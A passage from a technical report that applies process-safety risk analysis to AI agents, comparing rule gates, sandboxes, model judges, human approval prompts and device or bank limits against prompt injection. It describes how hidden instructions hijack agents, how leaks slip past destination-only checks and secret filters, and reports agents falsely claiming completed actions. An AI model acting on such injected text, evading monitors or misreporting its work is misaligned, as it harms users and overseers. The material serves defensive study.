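| NOMOS, banking | 46.5% → 0% | 79.2% → 70.8% |
| NOMOS, travel | 10.0% → 3.6% | 75.0% → 70.0% |
| NOMOS, office work | 7.3% → 0% | 87.5% → 65.0% |
| NOMOS, Slack | 70.5% → 0% | 90.5% → 14.3% |

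Progent's remaining failures came from requests such as "pay the bill, like last month". Such a request doesn't specify an account, so rules based on it cannot distinguish the attacker's account from the right one. NOMOS uses a standing rule that money may go only to someone the user has named or paid before, but this also blocks payment of genuine bills from new suppliers.

The loss of usefulness varies so much because NOMOS treats any recipient, link or file that the user did not name as untrusted. Banking customers usually name the payee, while a Slack task might require the agent to message whoever a document mentions. A law office's agent would have the same problem if it had to find addresses in letters. A contact list for each case would avoid much of this problem, because the lawyers would have approved the names in advance.

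How much a tool list reduces the number of ordinary tasks an agent completes also depends on the model. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) recalculated results for the same kind of tool list with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and found that 6.5 percent of attacks succeeded. The agent completed 69.7 percent of ordinary tasks with the list and 67.1 percent without it. An office should therefore measure the effect on ordinary tasks with its own model before it rejects a simple list.

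Rules can fail silently, just as network settings can. In one version of the Slack rules, a rule against unknown recipients checked for a field called "recipient" in tools that didn't have one. The rule loaded normally but never blocked anything, and 15 of 105 attacks got through. A check that compared the rules with the tools' fields fixed this. In another test, with no checks, 8 of 14 rules for an airline agent and 3 of 5 for a shop could not work. One of the shop's rules required customers to prove their identity before the agent did anything, which blocked the lookup needed to verify their identity.

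A rule that works correctly still allows a permitted action with a harmful purpose. In 8 of 288 banking attacks, the NOMOS gate allowed an injected payment because it went to somebody the customer had paid before. With another model as the agent, this happened in 11 of 140 attacks, and the payments totaled $41,250. AgentDojo did not count these attacks as successful because the money did not reach the attacker's account, so the zeros in the table make the gate look more effective than it was. The law office has the same weakness whenever the opposing lawyer is on the list of approved recipients.

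### Assuming that the agent is hijacked

Most AgentDojo figures combine the gate's strength with the model's own resistance to attack, and a layers of protection analysis must not count that resistance twice. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, separate the two by assuming that the attacker already controls the agent and looking for any permitted sequence of tool calls that would achieve the attacker's goal.

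The gate Sapien keeps track of what has already happened. For a refund, it can require the agent to read the list of transactions first, then pay only a sender on that list and only the amount received. With Sapien, 5 to 7 percent of AgentDojo attacks remained possible, compared with 13 to 17 percent with a tool list. The agent completed one to five fewer of the 97 tasks than without rules.

Results were much worse on Toolathlon, a benchmark of longer tasks. Tiffany and colleagues wrote attacks that misuse the tools a task requires. Sapien left 35 percent of these attacks possible, and the tool list left 68 percent possible. On both benchmarks, more than four fifths of the remaining attacks depended on meaning, which a fixed rule cannot judge. Usually the agent used a permitted tool to write harmful content.

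The Toolathlon figure is probably the better guide for the law office, whose agent always needs to send e-mail. A layer with a miss rate of 35 percent reduces risk by a factor of less than three, well short of the factor of ten that an ordinary protection layer gets. The figure is also a share of attack goals, so an attacker who knows the rules could choose a goal that the rules permit.

*Bounded Agents* (2026) describes a similar test that inserts the attacker's tool call directly, as if the model had no resistance. Attacks succeeded despite the controls in 18 of 609 task-attack pairs. Four of the 18 succeeded because the policy lacked an entry for a dangerous combination of actions, the kind of gap an untested rule set is likely to contain.

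### Separating instructions from data

A rule gate intervenes after the model has chosen an action, whereas CaMeL (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) tries to stop hidden instructions from influencing that choice. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains how CaMeL works. A planner model sees the user's request but none of the documents, and writes a short program for the task. A second model reads the documents but has no tools. An interpreter runs the program, labels each piece of data with its source and permitted readers, and checks those labels against a policy before each tool call.

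Suppose a lawyer asks the agent to summarise a contract and send the summary to the client. The planner writes a program that opens the contract, has the second model summarise it, and sends one e-mail. A hidden instruction in the contract may distort the summary, but it cannot add a second e-mail. But if the contract supplies an address, the plan may still use it unless the policy forbids this. CaMeL also does not stop the planner from choosing the wrong client, because that mistake comes from the trusted part of the system.

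In the original tests, agents completed 77 percent of AgentDojo tasks with CaMeL and 84 percent without it. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL with five models on industrial maintenance tasks in which one agent delegates work to others. CaMeL reduced completion by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Most failures occurred because the planner had to commit to a plan before any agent had seen the data. Stronger models seem to anticipate more of what can happen when they plan.

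Peters-Gill and colleagues also split AgentDojo's tools among several agents and gave each agent its own CaMeL protection. Across the five models, average attack success fell from 12.9 to 0.2 percent. In all the attacks that still succeeded, one agent passed text from a document to the next agent, which treated it as an instruction. Sending instructions and data through separate channels reduced the rate to zero. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, so its result provides little evidence about the added protection.

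The detailed tracking can hurt task completion more than it helps security. *SPA* (2026), which also has the agent plan before it reads anything, reports that planning alone let only 4 of 949 attacks succeed. Tracking the origin of each piece of data stopped those four but cut task completion from 53 to 29 percent.

### When the permitted route carries the leak

Completely cutting the network is the strongest measure against a leak, but it also stops useful messages. In *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, Singh and Srinivasa (2026) tested ways around this tradeoff with a coding agent on a local open model. They ran each of 30 small tasks twice under five setups. Eighteen of the tasks contained a hidden instruction.

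| Setup | Attacks that did harm, out of 36 | Ordinary tasks completed, out of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 12 | 24 |
| Rule gate | 6 | 24 |
| Sandbox without a network | 0 | 12 |
| Both, with a program outside the sandbox that forwards approved requests | 4 | 24 |
| The same, with a search for known secrets in each message | 2 | 24 |

The sandbox prevented all the harm, but every task that needed the network failed. The forwarding program made those tasks work again but also allowed some of the leaks, because it checked a message's destination but not its contents. Singh and Srinivasa sum this up as "destination authorization is not payload authorization". The search for secrets missed a password that the agent sent without its usual label and, in a separate test, missed encoded secrets.

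They also tried approving the content itself, so that the program would forward only a fixed public message, exactly as written. This blocked both attacks, but also both legitimate uploads, because the agent had written a line break in a different form. After they allowed for such differences, the legitimate messages went through and the attacks still failed. The method suits a standard status report or a receipt, but an office cannot approve the exact text of every letter in advance. After each of the strict version's four refusals, the agent reported that it had published the message, so an agent's own account is poor evidence that an action took place.

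When the agent asked to change a protected file under a second name, the gate checked only the harmless name and approved the request. The sandbox blocked the change because it acts on the file itself. Using both safeguards therefore protects files better than using one, but combining them adds nothing once a program outside the sandbox forwards whatever the gate approves.

### Credit in the law office's calculation

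Isolation does not count as a layer in the wrong-address scenario, because the agent is supposed to read the file and send e-mail. The rule that counts there is still the list of recipients for each case. A tested network list on the office's router could reasonably count as a layer with a PFD of 0.1 against a hidden instruction to upload files to an unknown website. It can stop the upload by itself, and the agent cannot edit it. A list on the agent's own server could count the same way only if the agent cannot obtain administrator rights there.

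*AGENTWARD* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes five protective layers, each of which can block an action that an earlier one allowed. But later layers also reuse the earlier ones' analysis and risk labels, so one wrong label could mislead several of them. An analyst should therefore not multiply five failure probabilities as if the layers were independent.

Safeguards on different routes do not multiply either. Suppose a hijacked agent can leak a file through the web or by e-mail, and each route has its own filter with a 10 percent chance of letting the file through. It is tempting to multiply the two and get 1 percent. But the agent needs only one open route, so if the filters fail independently, the chance of a leak is

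*1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19*

Closing the web route completely lowers this to 0.1. Adding a second filter there, independent of the first and with the same miss rate, would lower it only to about 0.11 and give the office another safeguard to test.

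## Tests of model judges and human approval

Most of the attacks that Tiffany and colleagues' rules let through depended on meaning, such as harmful content in a message the agent had permission to send. Catching these attacks requires reading the message and comparing it with what the user wanted. A model judge can do this in about a second, and a person can do it if the program waits and the person pays attention.

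### A judge on the office's own server

When the agent proposes a tool call, the program running the agent pauses and sends a prompt to the judge. *StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the full prompt for a judge small enough to run on an office machine. The prompt contains the user's request, the earlier calls and their results, the proposed call, and the list of available tools. The judge writes a few sentences on where the action came from, whose purpose it serves, and what would happen if it went ahead. It then returns "safe" or "unsafe". If the answer is "unsafe", the program blocks the call and asks the agent to revise it.

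This judge has 4 billion parameters, which need about 8 gigabytes of memory at two bytes each, or 2 gigabytes when compressed to half a byte each, plus some more for the text it reads. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, each check took 0.6 seconds. A typical AgentDojo task needed about four checks, which made up 7 percent of the total time. Checks would take longer on slower hardware. An office could save the memory by using the agent's own model as the judge, but the two would then miss the same problems.

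A judge's input matters more than its speed. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the hosted judge in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. This judge receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's comments or the tool results. The agent therefore cannot persuade the judge to approve an action, and a hidden instruction in a document never reaches the judge directly. The judge also performed better on Anthropic's own test set without the comments and tool results.

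The drawback is that the judge cannot tell where a detail came from. In the law office, it would receive an address but not the contact list that shows whose address it is. The mail server could fill this gap by adding the case's contacts from its own records to the judge's prompt. StepGuard's judge reads tool results, so it lacks this protection against instructions hidden in them.

### What a small judge gives up

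StepGuard, a small judge trained for the job, averaged 84.8 percent accuracy on two standard tests of individual agent actions, compared with 81.3 percent for GPT-5.4, a hosted OpenAI model from March 2026. It was less effective on unfamiliar work. It cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 25.1 to 1.2 percent on AgentDojo, but only from 21.2 to 9.3 percent on AgentDyn, a benchmark with longer and less predictable tasks.

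A hosted judge also benefits from its provider's updates. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the safety company Apollo Research attacked Claude Code's judge and shared some of the successful attacks. Anthropic then gave the judge more information about the environment it protects, and its miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12 to 7 percent. A local judge doesn't change until the office installs a new version. An attacker can also download the same judge and test attacks on it in private.

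### Miss rates and false alarms

Some models sold as guards are unsuited to agents. Meta built Llama Guard 3 to recognise harmful text, but a misdirected payment contains no harmful text. *ToolSafe* (2026) compares Llama Guard 3 with TS-Guard, a model trained to check tool calls, on actions from AgentDojo. The table's false-alarm rates for these two models are calculated from the published accuracy scores.

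Anthropic tested the first version of its judge on 52 real actions in which Claude Code had gone beyond what the user wanted, and on 10,000 ordinary calls by its employees. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) then tested the same product on deliberately ambiguous requests, in which the user's goal was clear but the target or scope was not.

| Judge | Test | Dangerous cases missed | Harmless cases flagged |
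|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, local | Single actions from AgentDojo | 78% | about 4% |
| TS-Guard, local | Single actions from AgentDojo | 11% | about 7% |
| StepGuard, local | 100 complete agent runs, labelled by hand | 12% | 24% |
| Claude Code's judge, hosted | Real actions at Anthropic | 17% | 0.4% |
| Claude Code's judge, hosted | Ambiguous requests | 70% | 32% |

Anthropic's 17 percent miss rate is based on only 52 dangerous cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 percent. The 70 percent miss rate that Ji and colleagues found is compatible with this, because they chose requests that are hard to judge. Their 70 percent also covers only the actions that the judge examined. More than a third of the actions that changed something were edits inside the project folder, which Claude Code allows without sending them to the judge. The miss rate was 81 percent when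 these edits were included.

Anthropic examined the judge's misses and found that it usually recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the judge treated this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. The same problem would arise if a lawyer wrote "send it to Wong" in a case involving two people called Wong. The office should therefore expect more misses on vague instructions than on clear ones.

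Even a low false-alarm rate adds up over a long task. If answering a letter takes thirty calls and the judge wrongly blocks 0.4 percent of them, about one letter in nine will have at least one false alarm. After a block, Claude Code lets the agent look for another way, and it hands over to the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. This keeps work moving but gives the agent more attempts to get past the judge than a gate that locks after one block.

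A judge that reads only a command's text also misses harm hidden in the program the command starts. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, built a system called Caper that runs each command in a sandbox without a network, gives the judge a short report of what changed, and undoes the changes if the judge objects. Without any approval step, 19.7 percent of 682 coding tasks ended in harm. With five systems that relied on text, between 14.8 and 18.8 percent did, compared with 6.7 percent with Caper. Caper's median check took 3.2 seconds.

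Wu and colleagues also wrote 102 tasks in which a tool secretly deletes or overwrites a file, and paired each with a task in which the same command is harmless. Caper blocked 84 percent of the harmful commands and 1 percent of the harmless ones. Without the report, its judge blocked 62 percent of the harmless commands. The report helped a weaker judge model less. Its false blocks fell from 54 to 5 percent, but the share of tasks that ended in harm rose from 26 to 33 percent. Better evidence may therefore reduce a small local judge's false blocks without helping it catch more harmful commands.

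A sandbox can't undo a sent e-mail, but the law office could get a similar benefit by having the mail server hold each message and show the model judge the finished text and the actual attachment.

### What process safety requires of an operator

Crediting an operator with a factor of up to 10 requires written instructions, training and enough time. Chambers's *HSE Experience of Incorporating Human Reliability into LOPA and SIL Analysis* (2016), a talk on how Britain's regulator reviews such claims, adds several more conditions. The operator has to complete the whole sequence of "detect – think – do", although companies often claim credit for detecting alone. The company also needs records of how operators perform. The calculation uses the chance of human error per demand in place of the PFD. Analysts should estimate that chance after studying how people actually do the task, but Chambers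 finds that such studies are rare.

The regulator gives no credit for an operator's response if the operator uses a valve that belongs to another layer, relies on the ordinary control system's sensor and alarm display, or has other demands on their time. An approval prompt can easily have all three problems. If the lawyer's "reject" button and the judge's refusal both work through the same gate program, a fault in that program disables both. If the agent's own program displays the prompt, the lawyer is relying on the equivalent of the ordinary control system's display. The lawyer also nearly always has other work to do.

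An approval prompt is also a poor alarm because it appears whether or not something is wrong. The office's prompt would appear for every outgoing file, while an alarm at a petrol depot sounds only when the fuel level is too high.

### How people respond to approval prompts

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97 percent of its permission prompts. Most prompts concern harmless commands, so this alone doesn't show carelessness. Anthropic therefore had a research company pay 1,053 testers to do coding work, and partway through each session the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 percent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. The testers had less to lose than people working on their own projects, but they knew that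 somebody was evaluating them.

A person who catches 13.6 percent of dangerous actions has a PFD of 0.86. With the recipient list at its more defensible 0.1, the law office's calculation becomes

*10 a year × 0.1 × 0.86 = 0.86 a year*

or almost one leaked file every year, instead of the one in ten years that an attentive second person would give.

Anthropic found that 62 percent of users had turned approval prompts off at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) finds that user review contributed to the trouble in 105 of 290 reports about agents and files. In 80 of these, the user had approved everything in advance, and in 31, the prompt did not show what the command would do to the files. Software practitioners interviewed and surveyed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) watched their agents more or less closely depending on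 how risky the task felt, how much they trusted the agent, and how much time and energy they had.

A better approval prompt helps people review an agent's requests. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to decide whether to approve 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. In one case, the user has told the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the agent attaches a file that it built from the raw invoices. The recipient is correct and the file name looks harmless, so only the file's history reveals the problem.

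With an ordinary prompt, participants approved 55 percent of the unsafe requests. Showing the exact details of the call lowered this to 43 percent, and adding the user's original instruction and a full log lowered it to 33 percent. Also stating the combined consequence in plain words lowered it to 24 percent, though this last drop could be due to chance. The median decision with that final version took 33 seconds, twice as long as with the ordinary prompt. At that rate, reviewing the law office's 20 messages a day would take 11 minutes, which is manageable. But people who expect one bad request in 500 will probably be less alert than these participants, who saw one in two.

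Showing people fewer prompts may not be enough. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven actions went beyond the task, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. People who had to approve every action allowed 40 percent of those seven. For another group, a model sent only ten actions to people for approval, including all seven that went too far, and people allowed 46 percent of those seven. Both groups saw the same neutral descriptions of the actions, so explaining why the model had stopped an action might have helped.

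Participants in Yan's remaining group first wrote their own rules, mostly choosing "ask me" over "allow" or "never". They then approved 67 percent of the excessive actions they were asked about. Not all of these approvals were mistakes. Nearly everyone allowed a call to the airport to confirm a flight, and some may have been glad of it.

### Replacing prompts with an automatic check

In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and Team plans. In this mode, the judge replaces most prompts. Anthropic extended the default to most of its other apps from late October. The main evidence for the change is that the judge blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands in the study with paid testers.

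Anthropic's counts also show that human approval added little to the model judge. The judge missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers rejected just six of those, so the two together would have missed 110. The testers caught 13.6 percent of all the dangerous commands but only 5 percent of the ones the judge missed.

Anthropic examined sessions from real use that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not asked for occurred in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. Users chose the mode themselves, so part of the difference may come from the kind of work they did.

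Anthropic also commissioned the testing company Trajectory Labs to try 72 attacks with hidden instructions, ten times each. None succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. But only about one attempt in a thousand succeeded without auto mode, so the result mostly reflects the models' own resistance and is very weak evidence about the judge. The figures for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, are more informative about automatic review. Its reviewer cut successful attacks from 19.0 to 5.8 percent, so it let through about three in ten of the attacks that the model had not resisted. Willison (2026), a software developer who had predicted a security disaster involving coding agents, would love to believe the results for Claude but wants more independent confirmation.

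The comparison with manual review therefore rests mostly on a developer's tests of its own product. The difference between 13.6 and 89 percent is so large that its direction is hard to doubt, at least for obviously dangerous commands. Anthropic still recommends manual review of high-stakes changes to live systems.

### Who approves, and what they read

Someone who works alone with an agent usually both sets the task and approves the actions. If a lawyer has typed the wrong client's name, the approval prompt will show the name the lawyer expects, and the lawyer will approve it. A colleague who knows the case has not made that mistake and has less interest in finishing the task. An analyst should therefore give the lone user no credit for catching errors in their own instructions, for the same reason that a work team cannot count twice in one scenario. The user can still catch the agent's errors.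 None of these studies compared lone users with colleagues, so they do not show how much better a second person is.

A model judge or human approver is a weaker check if the agent writes the summary they read. An agent that has mistaken the opposing lawyer for the client will describe its message to that lawyer as a letter to the client. Agents also misreport what they have done. *Safe Systems with Unsafe Agents* (Bellay, Balint and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that carries out only the first and last of five steps but reports completing all five.

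Hossain and colleagues avoid this problem by building the prompt from a separate record of the agent's calls and of which files went into which others. But the program that reads this record detected 89 percent of the violations in a test, and a reviewer would get no warning about the rest. In the law office, the mail server could supply the recipient's role in the case and the attachment's true origin.

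### What people can catch

People may still be useful as a safeguard despite the poor results for permission prompts. Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans the agent presents before it starts work, compared with 3 percent of permission prompts. Many of the plan rejections probably concern quality rather than safety, but they show that people read a question when the answer matters to them.

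People also know things that aren't available to a rule or a judge. The judge's typical mistake is to misread what the user agreed to, and the user can correct that in a few seconds. A lawyer may notice that a sentence in a polite letter to a permitted recipient reveals the lowest settlement the client would accept. No one would have thought to write a rule against that sentence, and a judge without information about the client's limit would find nothing wrong with it. Even after a user approves a plan, the agent may depart from it, so irreversible actions still need their own check.

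### Conditions for credit

The office could credit a model judge with a factor of up to 10, the limit for automatic systems not designed to the process standard. It would first have to measure a miss rate of 10 percent or less on its own kinds of messages, including those with vague instructions. The judge should run where the agent cannot change it, and take the message from the mail server. If the judge crashes or takes too long, the server should hold the message. The better results in the table, with miss rates of 11 to 17 percent, would justify a factor of 6 to 9 for similar actions, but the 70 percent miss rate for ambiguous requests justifies almost no credit.

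A human reviewer could earn the same factor if the reviewer is a colleague who did not set the task, sees only a few messages a day, and reads facts from the server's records along with the reason for the hold. The message must wait as long as the colleague needs, and a rejection must stop it even if the judge's program has failed. Chambers notes that it is hard to know whether operators keep up their initial performance, so the office should keep mixing in messages with deliberately wrong addresses and withdraw the factor if the colleague starts to miss them.

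The judge can select the few messages. Anthropic's judge starts with a quick check that errs on the side of blocking, which by itself missed 6.6 percent of the real dangerous actions and flagged 8.5 percent of the harmless ones. At those rates, the law office's colleague would see fewer than two harmless messages per working day instead of 20. But the colleague never sees what the judge misses, so the two failure rates must not be multiplied. If the colleague misses one in ten of the dangerous messages that the judge flags, the pair counts as a single layer with a PFD of

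*0.066 + 0.934 × 0.1 ≈ 0.16*

Together with the recipient list at 0.1, this gives the office about one leak every six years. This rate is still 16 times the target, but careless clicking would lead to almost one leak a year.

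## Limits set by machines, banks and other services

Machines, banks and other services can limit an agent's actions at the point where they take effect, whatever the agent read or intended. A bank that refuses to pay out more than $2,000 a day, for example, needs to know only the amounts. A model judge or a colleague has to read a message to decide whether it is safe, which is a problem when the message is confidential. Most of the evidence for such service limits comes from engineering practice and demonstrations, and few sources report measured miss rates.

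### Interlocks, trips and stops

HSE, Britain's workplace-safety regulator, distinguishes between interlocks and trips. An interlock prevents a control action that could start a hazard, such as firing a laboratory laser while its cover is open. A trip detects that a process has left its safe limits and shuts it down. An interlock resets itself once the condition clears, whereas HSE wants a trip to stay tripped unless the designers can justify an automatic reset.

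Both should also work when power or communication fails. HSE recommends valves and switches that move to the safe position when they lose their signal, for instance because a spring closes them. A watchdog timer does the same for software. The controlling program has to send a signal at regular intervals, such as every second, and the machine stops if the signal doesn't arrive. This catches an agent that has crashed, but one that is still running and doing the wrong thing will keep sending the signal.

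Universal Robots' *Safety Functions Table* lists limits on position, speed, force, momentum and power for the company's robot arms. A safety controller enforces these limits separately from the standard controller. If an arm exceeds its force limit, the safety controller stops it. The standard controller then backs the arm away, but the company does not count that movement as part of the safety function.

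Universal Robots reports a dangerous failure rate below 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ per hour for each safety function, or about one failure in 630 years. That figure falls in the SIL 2 band for frequent demands. An owner who connects an outside sensor to the stop has to add the sensor's failure rate to it. The company warns against relying on the emergency stop for routine protection, because somebody has to press the button. If an agent runs a laboratory overnight with nobody there, the button provides no protection, but the force limit still works.

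### A simple monitor over an untrusted controller

A robot arm can usually just stop, but an aircraft in flight needs something to take over. Runtime assurance pairs a capable controller that engineers can't fully verify with a simpler one that they can. The best-known design is Simplex, by the computer scientist Lui Sha. *GURU* (2026) dates it to 2001 and mentions later uses in flight control and spacecraft.

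A drone can stall, or lose lift, when its wing is too slow or too steeply tilted. To prevent this, a simple monitor can check each command from an untrusted controller, such as a steep climb. The monitor reads the airspeed and checks whether the drone would still be safe if it followed the command until the next check, regardless of the reason for the command. If so, the command goes through. Otherwise, a trusted controller lowers the nose and adds power until the drone is well clear of a stall, then hands back control.

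The monitor has to act before the drone stalls. Suppose the drone stalls at 12 metres per second, can lose 2 metres per second between checks, and can lose another 1 before the trusted controller takes effect. The monitor then has to switch to that controller at 15 metres per second. If it checked less often, it would need a wider margin and would interrupt more safe flights.

*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports flight tests of a related system on an F-16 fighter jet. The system changes an unsafe command as little as it can, instead of switching between controllers. It kept the jet within limits on acceleration, altitude and area throughout the tests. The tests are good evidence that such a guard works on a real aircraft, but they show less about how it handles an AI's mistakes, because the commands came from a human pilot.

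### What Synergistic Simplex proves

*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) applies the design to self-driving cars. A machine-learning system drives, while a simpler safety layer detects obstacles using lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. If a proposed action fails the safety check, the safety layer reports which limit the action broke, and the driving system proposes another. If the new action also fails, the safety layer brakes the car.

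Bansal and colleagues prove that this procedure always ends in a safe action under three assumptions. First, the check never approves an unsafe action. Second, the car starts in a state where a safe action is available, and that action always leads to another such state. Third, the car stays within the conditions for which engineers verified the safety layer. The proof is short because, under these assumptions, every action either has passed the check or is the safe fallback.

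Under these assumptions, a second try is harmless. The law office's recipient list fails the first assumption because it lets some wrong addresses through, so each new attempt by the agent risks a leak.

The paper also proves when the safety layer may use information from the machine-learning system, which safety standards normally forbid. For example, the safety layer may use the lane detector to ignore a parked car in another lane. Lane detection and obstacle detection do not depend on each other, so the car is still safe if only obstacle detection fails. But the safety layer may not use an earlier processing step that feeds the obstacle detector, because one fault there could mislead both the obstacle detector and the safety layer.

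A safety layer that uses the lane detector protects less well than a fully separate one if lane and obstacle detection fail together. If each fault has a 50 percent chance of spreading along each connection, the chance of an unsafe result is 75 percent without a safety layer, 62.5 percent with one that uses the lane detector, and 50 percent with a fully separate one.

The law office can apply the same rule. Its mail server should check an address against a source other than the address book the agent used to choose it, such as a list of the parties' lawyers obtained from the court.

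The guarantee for the car also requires that the sensors work and that obstacles stand still or move away. Bansal and colleagues tested the design only in simulation, and they used a separate simulator for each direction of communication.

### Why an office is harder to guard than a drone

*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) adapts Simplex to changes that agents propose to cloud systems. These changes have to be checked in advance because an action like deleting a database happens in a single step, whereas a car's controller acts continuously and can correct a poor command a moment later. The system can strictly enforce its approval procedure, but its judgement of whether a change makes sense is only probabilistic. The law office has the same difficulty, because no instrument can measure whether a letter betrays a client in the way a drone's monitor can measure airspeed.

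Finding a safe fallback is harder too. *The Law of Stop* (2026) compares stopping an agent with shutting down a chemical plant, which operators must do in a set order. A stopped agent leaves behind scheduled tasks and instructions it has already sent, and somebody must deal with each one. If the office's off switch only ends the agent's program, tonight's scheduled e-mails will still go out.

### Declared limits in Anthropic's hardware standard

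In August 2026, Anthropic opened a research preview of its Model Hardware Standard, a specification for connecting AI agents to laboratory and factory equipment. *Anthropic makes first move into physical AI* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the standard works with any language model, including open ones, so a local agent could use it.

Each device has a driver, a program that translates simple commands such as "get temperature" into instructions for the device. The owner can add details in plain language, such as a robot arm's weight. The driver then produces a reference file for the agent that lists what the agent can adjust and "what safety limits will be enforced". Strands Agents' *Robots working together*, a post about Amazon's robot software, says that devices declare their bounds, interlocks and emergency stops, and that agents "operate within them by default".

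The phrase "by default" does not specify what happens if an agent ignores a limit. Suppose a heater must not exceed 60 degrees. If the limit appears only in the reference file, the agent knows about it but nothing enforces it. If the driver rejects higher settings, the limit is partly enforced, but an agent with administrator rights could edit the driver or bypass it. A thermostat inside the heater that cuts the power at 60 degrees is independent of the agent, provided the agent cannot change the thermostat's setting.

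Anthropic's announcement does not make clear which of these arrangements the standard requires. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) calls the standard an "interface claim", because a common driver cannot work out accurate limits or ensure that the owner has listed them all. The paper calls for certified interlocks and for emergency stops that don't depend on the model. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic MHS Lets AI Agents Control Machines, Raising Security Questions* (2026) adds that the announcement gives no details on authentication, permissions or protection of the drivers.

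Anthropic plans further safety evaluations before it makes the standard open source. It acknowledges that Claude's physical reasoning still needs expert oversight. Researchers at the biotech company Genentech had to explain to Claude that foam in protein samples was a physical problem, not a software bug.

Limits inside the device also apply to commands that no model reviews individually. Under the standard, an agent can write a script that runs many driver commands without the model reasoning about each one. A model judge might receive only the request to run the script, but a robot arm's safety controller would still check every movement. Universal Robots plans to support the standard, and its arms' own limits should apply whatever the driver permits.

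Dongxu Yang (2026), in *Device Context Protocol*, tested the effect of enforcing permissions, using a smart lamp and five language models. The models made 138 unauthorized calls to reboot the lamp. Basic checks under the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, let all 138 through because they did not cover permissions. Yang's protocol, which requires a permission for each command, blocked them all.

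The new protocol also blocked 125 of 160 calls that resulted from prompt injection. In most of these, the model had copied the attacker's text into the lamp's name label. An early version blocked far fewer because it didn't limit a label's length or characters. Out-of-range numbers were less of a problem, since the models usually corrected them without help.

But all these checks run on the host computer, and the lamp treats every command it receives as authorized. Yang chose this design to keep cheap devices simple. An agent on the same computer could bypass the checks if it could write directly to the lamp's cable. *Guarded Swarms in the Loop* (2026) makes the same criticism of runtime assurance in general, that an attacker can target the software that provides the guarantee.

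*Hardware-Enforced Semantic Coordination for Safety-Critical Real-Time Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes placing limits on thrust and movement in circuits next to the motors. For laboratory instruments, *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* recommends putting limits on travel, speed and exposure in the firmware (the software built into a device) or the instrument's control system, with ordinary tool code as the second choice. An owner can check whether a limit is enforced outside the driver by clearing everyone from the machine and sending a command slightly over the limit by a route that bypasses the driver.

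### Fixed bounds and confirmations on a drone server

*An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness* (Ramos Silva and Burke, 2026) reports some of the few measurements of limits enforced by a server. The server checks every command from a language model against altitude and speed limits and a geofence, a boundary on the map. It has its own geofence because somebody may have switched off the drone's.

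None of 110 simulated attempts to get a drone to leave its permitted zone succeeded. Some may have failed because the model declined the order, not because the fence around the zone blocked it. The checks took a median of 0.12 milliseconds.

Confirmations were less effective. When a model gave a dangerous command, the server replied with a warning and a code, and the model had to repeat the command with the code. Some models that had received hidden instructions did so and cut the simulated drone's motors, including one with 235 billion parameters and one with only 4 billion. Ramos Silva and Burke conclude that only the fixed bounds held unconditionally. A confirmation that the agent can complete by itself should therefore not count as a protection layer against a hijacked agent.

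The server had a second command that cut the motors, and at first that command needed no code. A limit has to cover every command with the same effect. Fixed bounds can also go wrong if they use the wrong reference point. Five times during development, confusion about where height was measured from turned "20 m above home" into a command to fly underground.

Ramos Silva and Burke wrote the safety tests for their own server and acknowledge that an outsider might think of other attacks. If the server loses track of the drone's state, it still accepts commands to land or hold position but rejects commands to take off or start a mission. A similar rule would suit an office agent, which could still draft letters and cancel payments when the contact list is unavailable, but not send or pay anything.

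### A daily cap at the bank

Suppose the law office's agent pays court fees and expert witnesses from an account that holds $300,000. The bank limits payments from the account to $2,000 a day. Only a partner can raise the limit, using a login that the agent cannot reach. Someone checks the statement every Monday morning. These details are assumptions, but they show how a cap works:

*largest loss = daily cap × calendar days on which wrong payments can go out*

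In the worst case, the agent starts making wrong payments just after Monday's check. It can pay out $2,000 that day, $2,000 on each of the next six days, and $2,000 early the following Monday, before anyone looks. That is eight calendar days:

*$2,000 × 8 = $16,000*

The bank's cap limits payments to the same total whether the agent misread an invoice, obeyed a hidden instruction or tried a thousand times, and however often the office's own safeguards fail together. For this to hold, the bank has to apply the cap to every way of paying from the account, including cards. If the agent can use a second account with its own cap, the limit is the sum of the two caps.

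A cap reduces the size of a loss, and a rule gate reduces how often one happens. Suppose a run of wrong payments would start once every five years and would empty the account if there were no cap.

| Safeguard | How often a run gets through | Largest loss per run | Average loss, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Once in 5 years | $300,000 | $60,000 a year |
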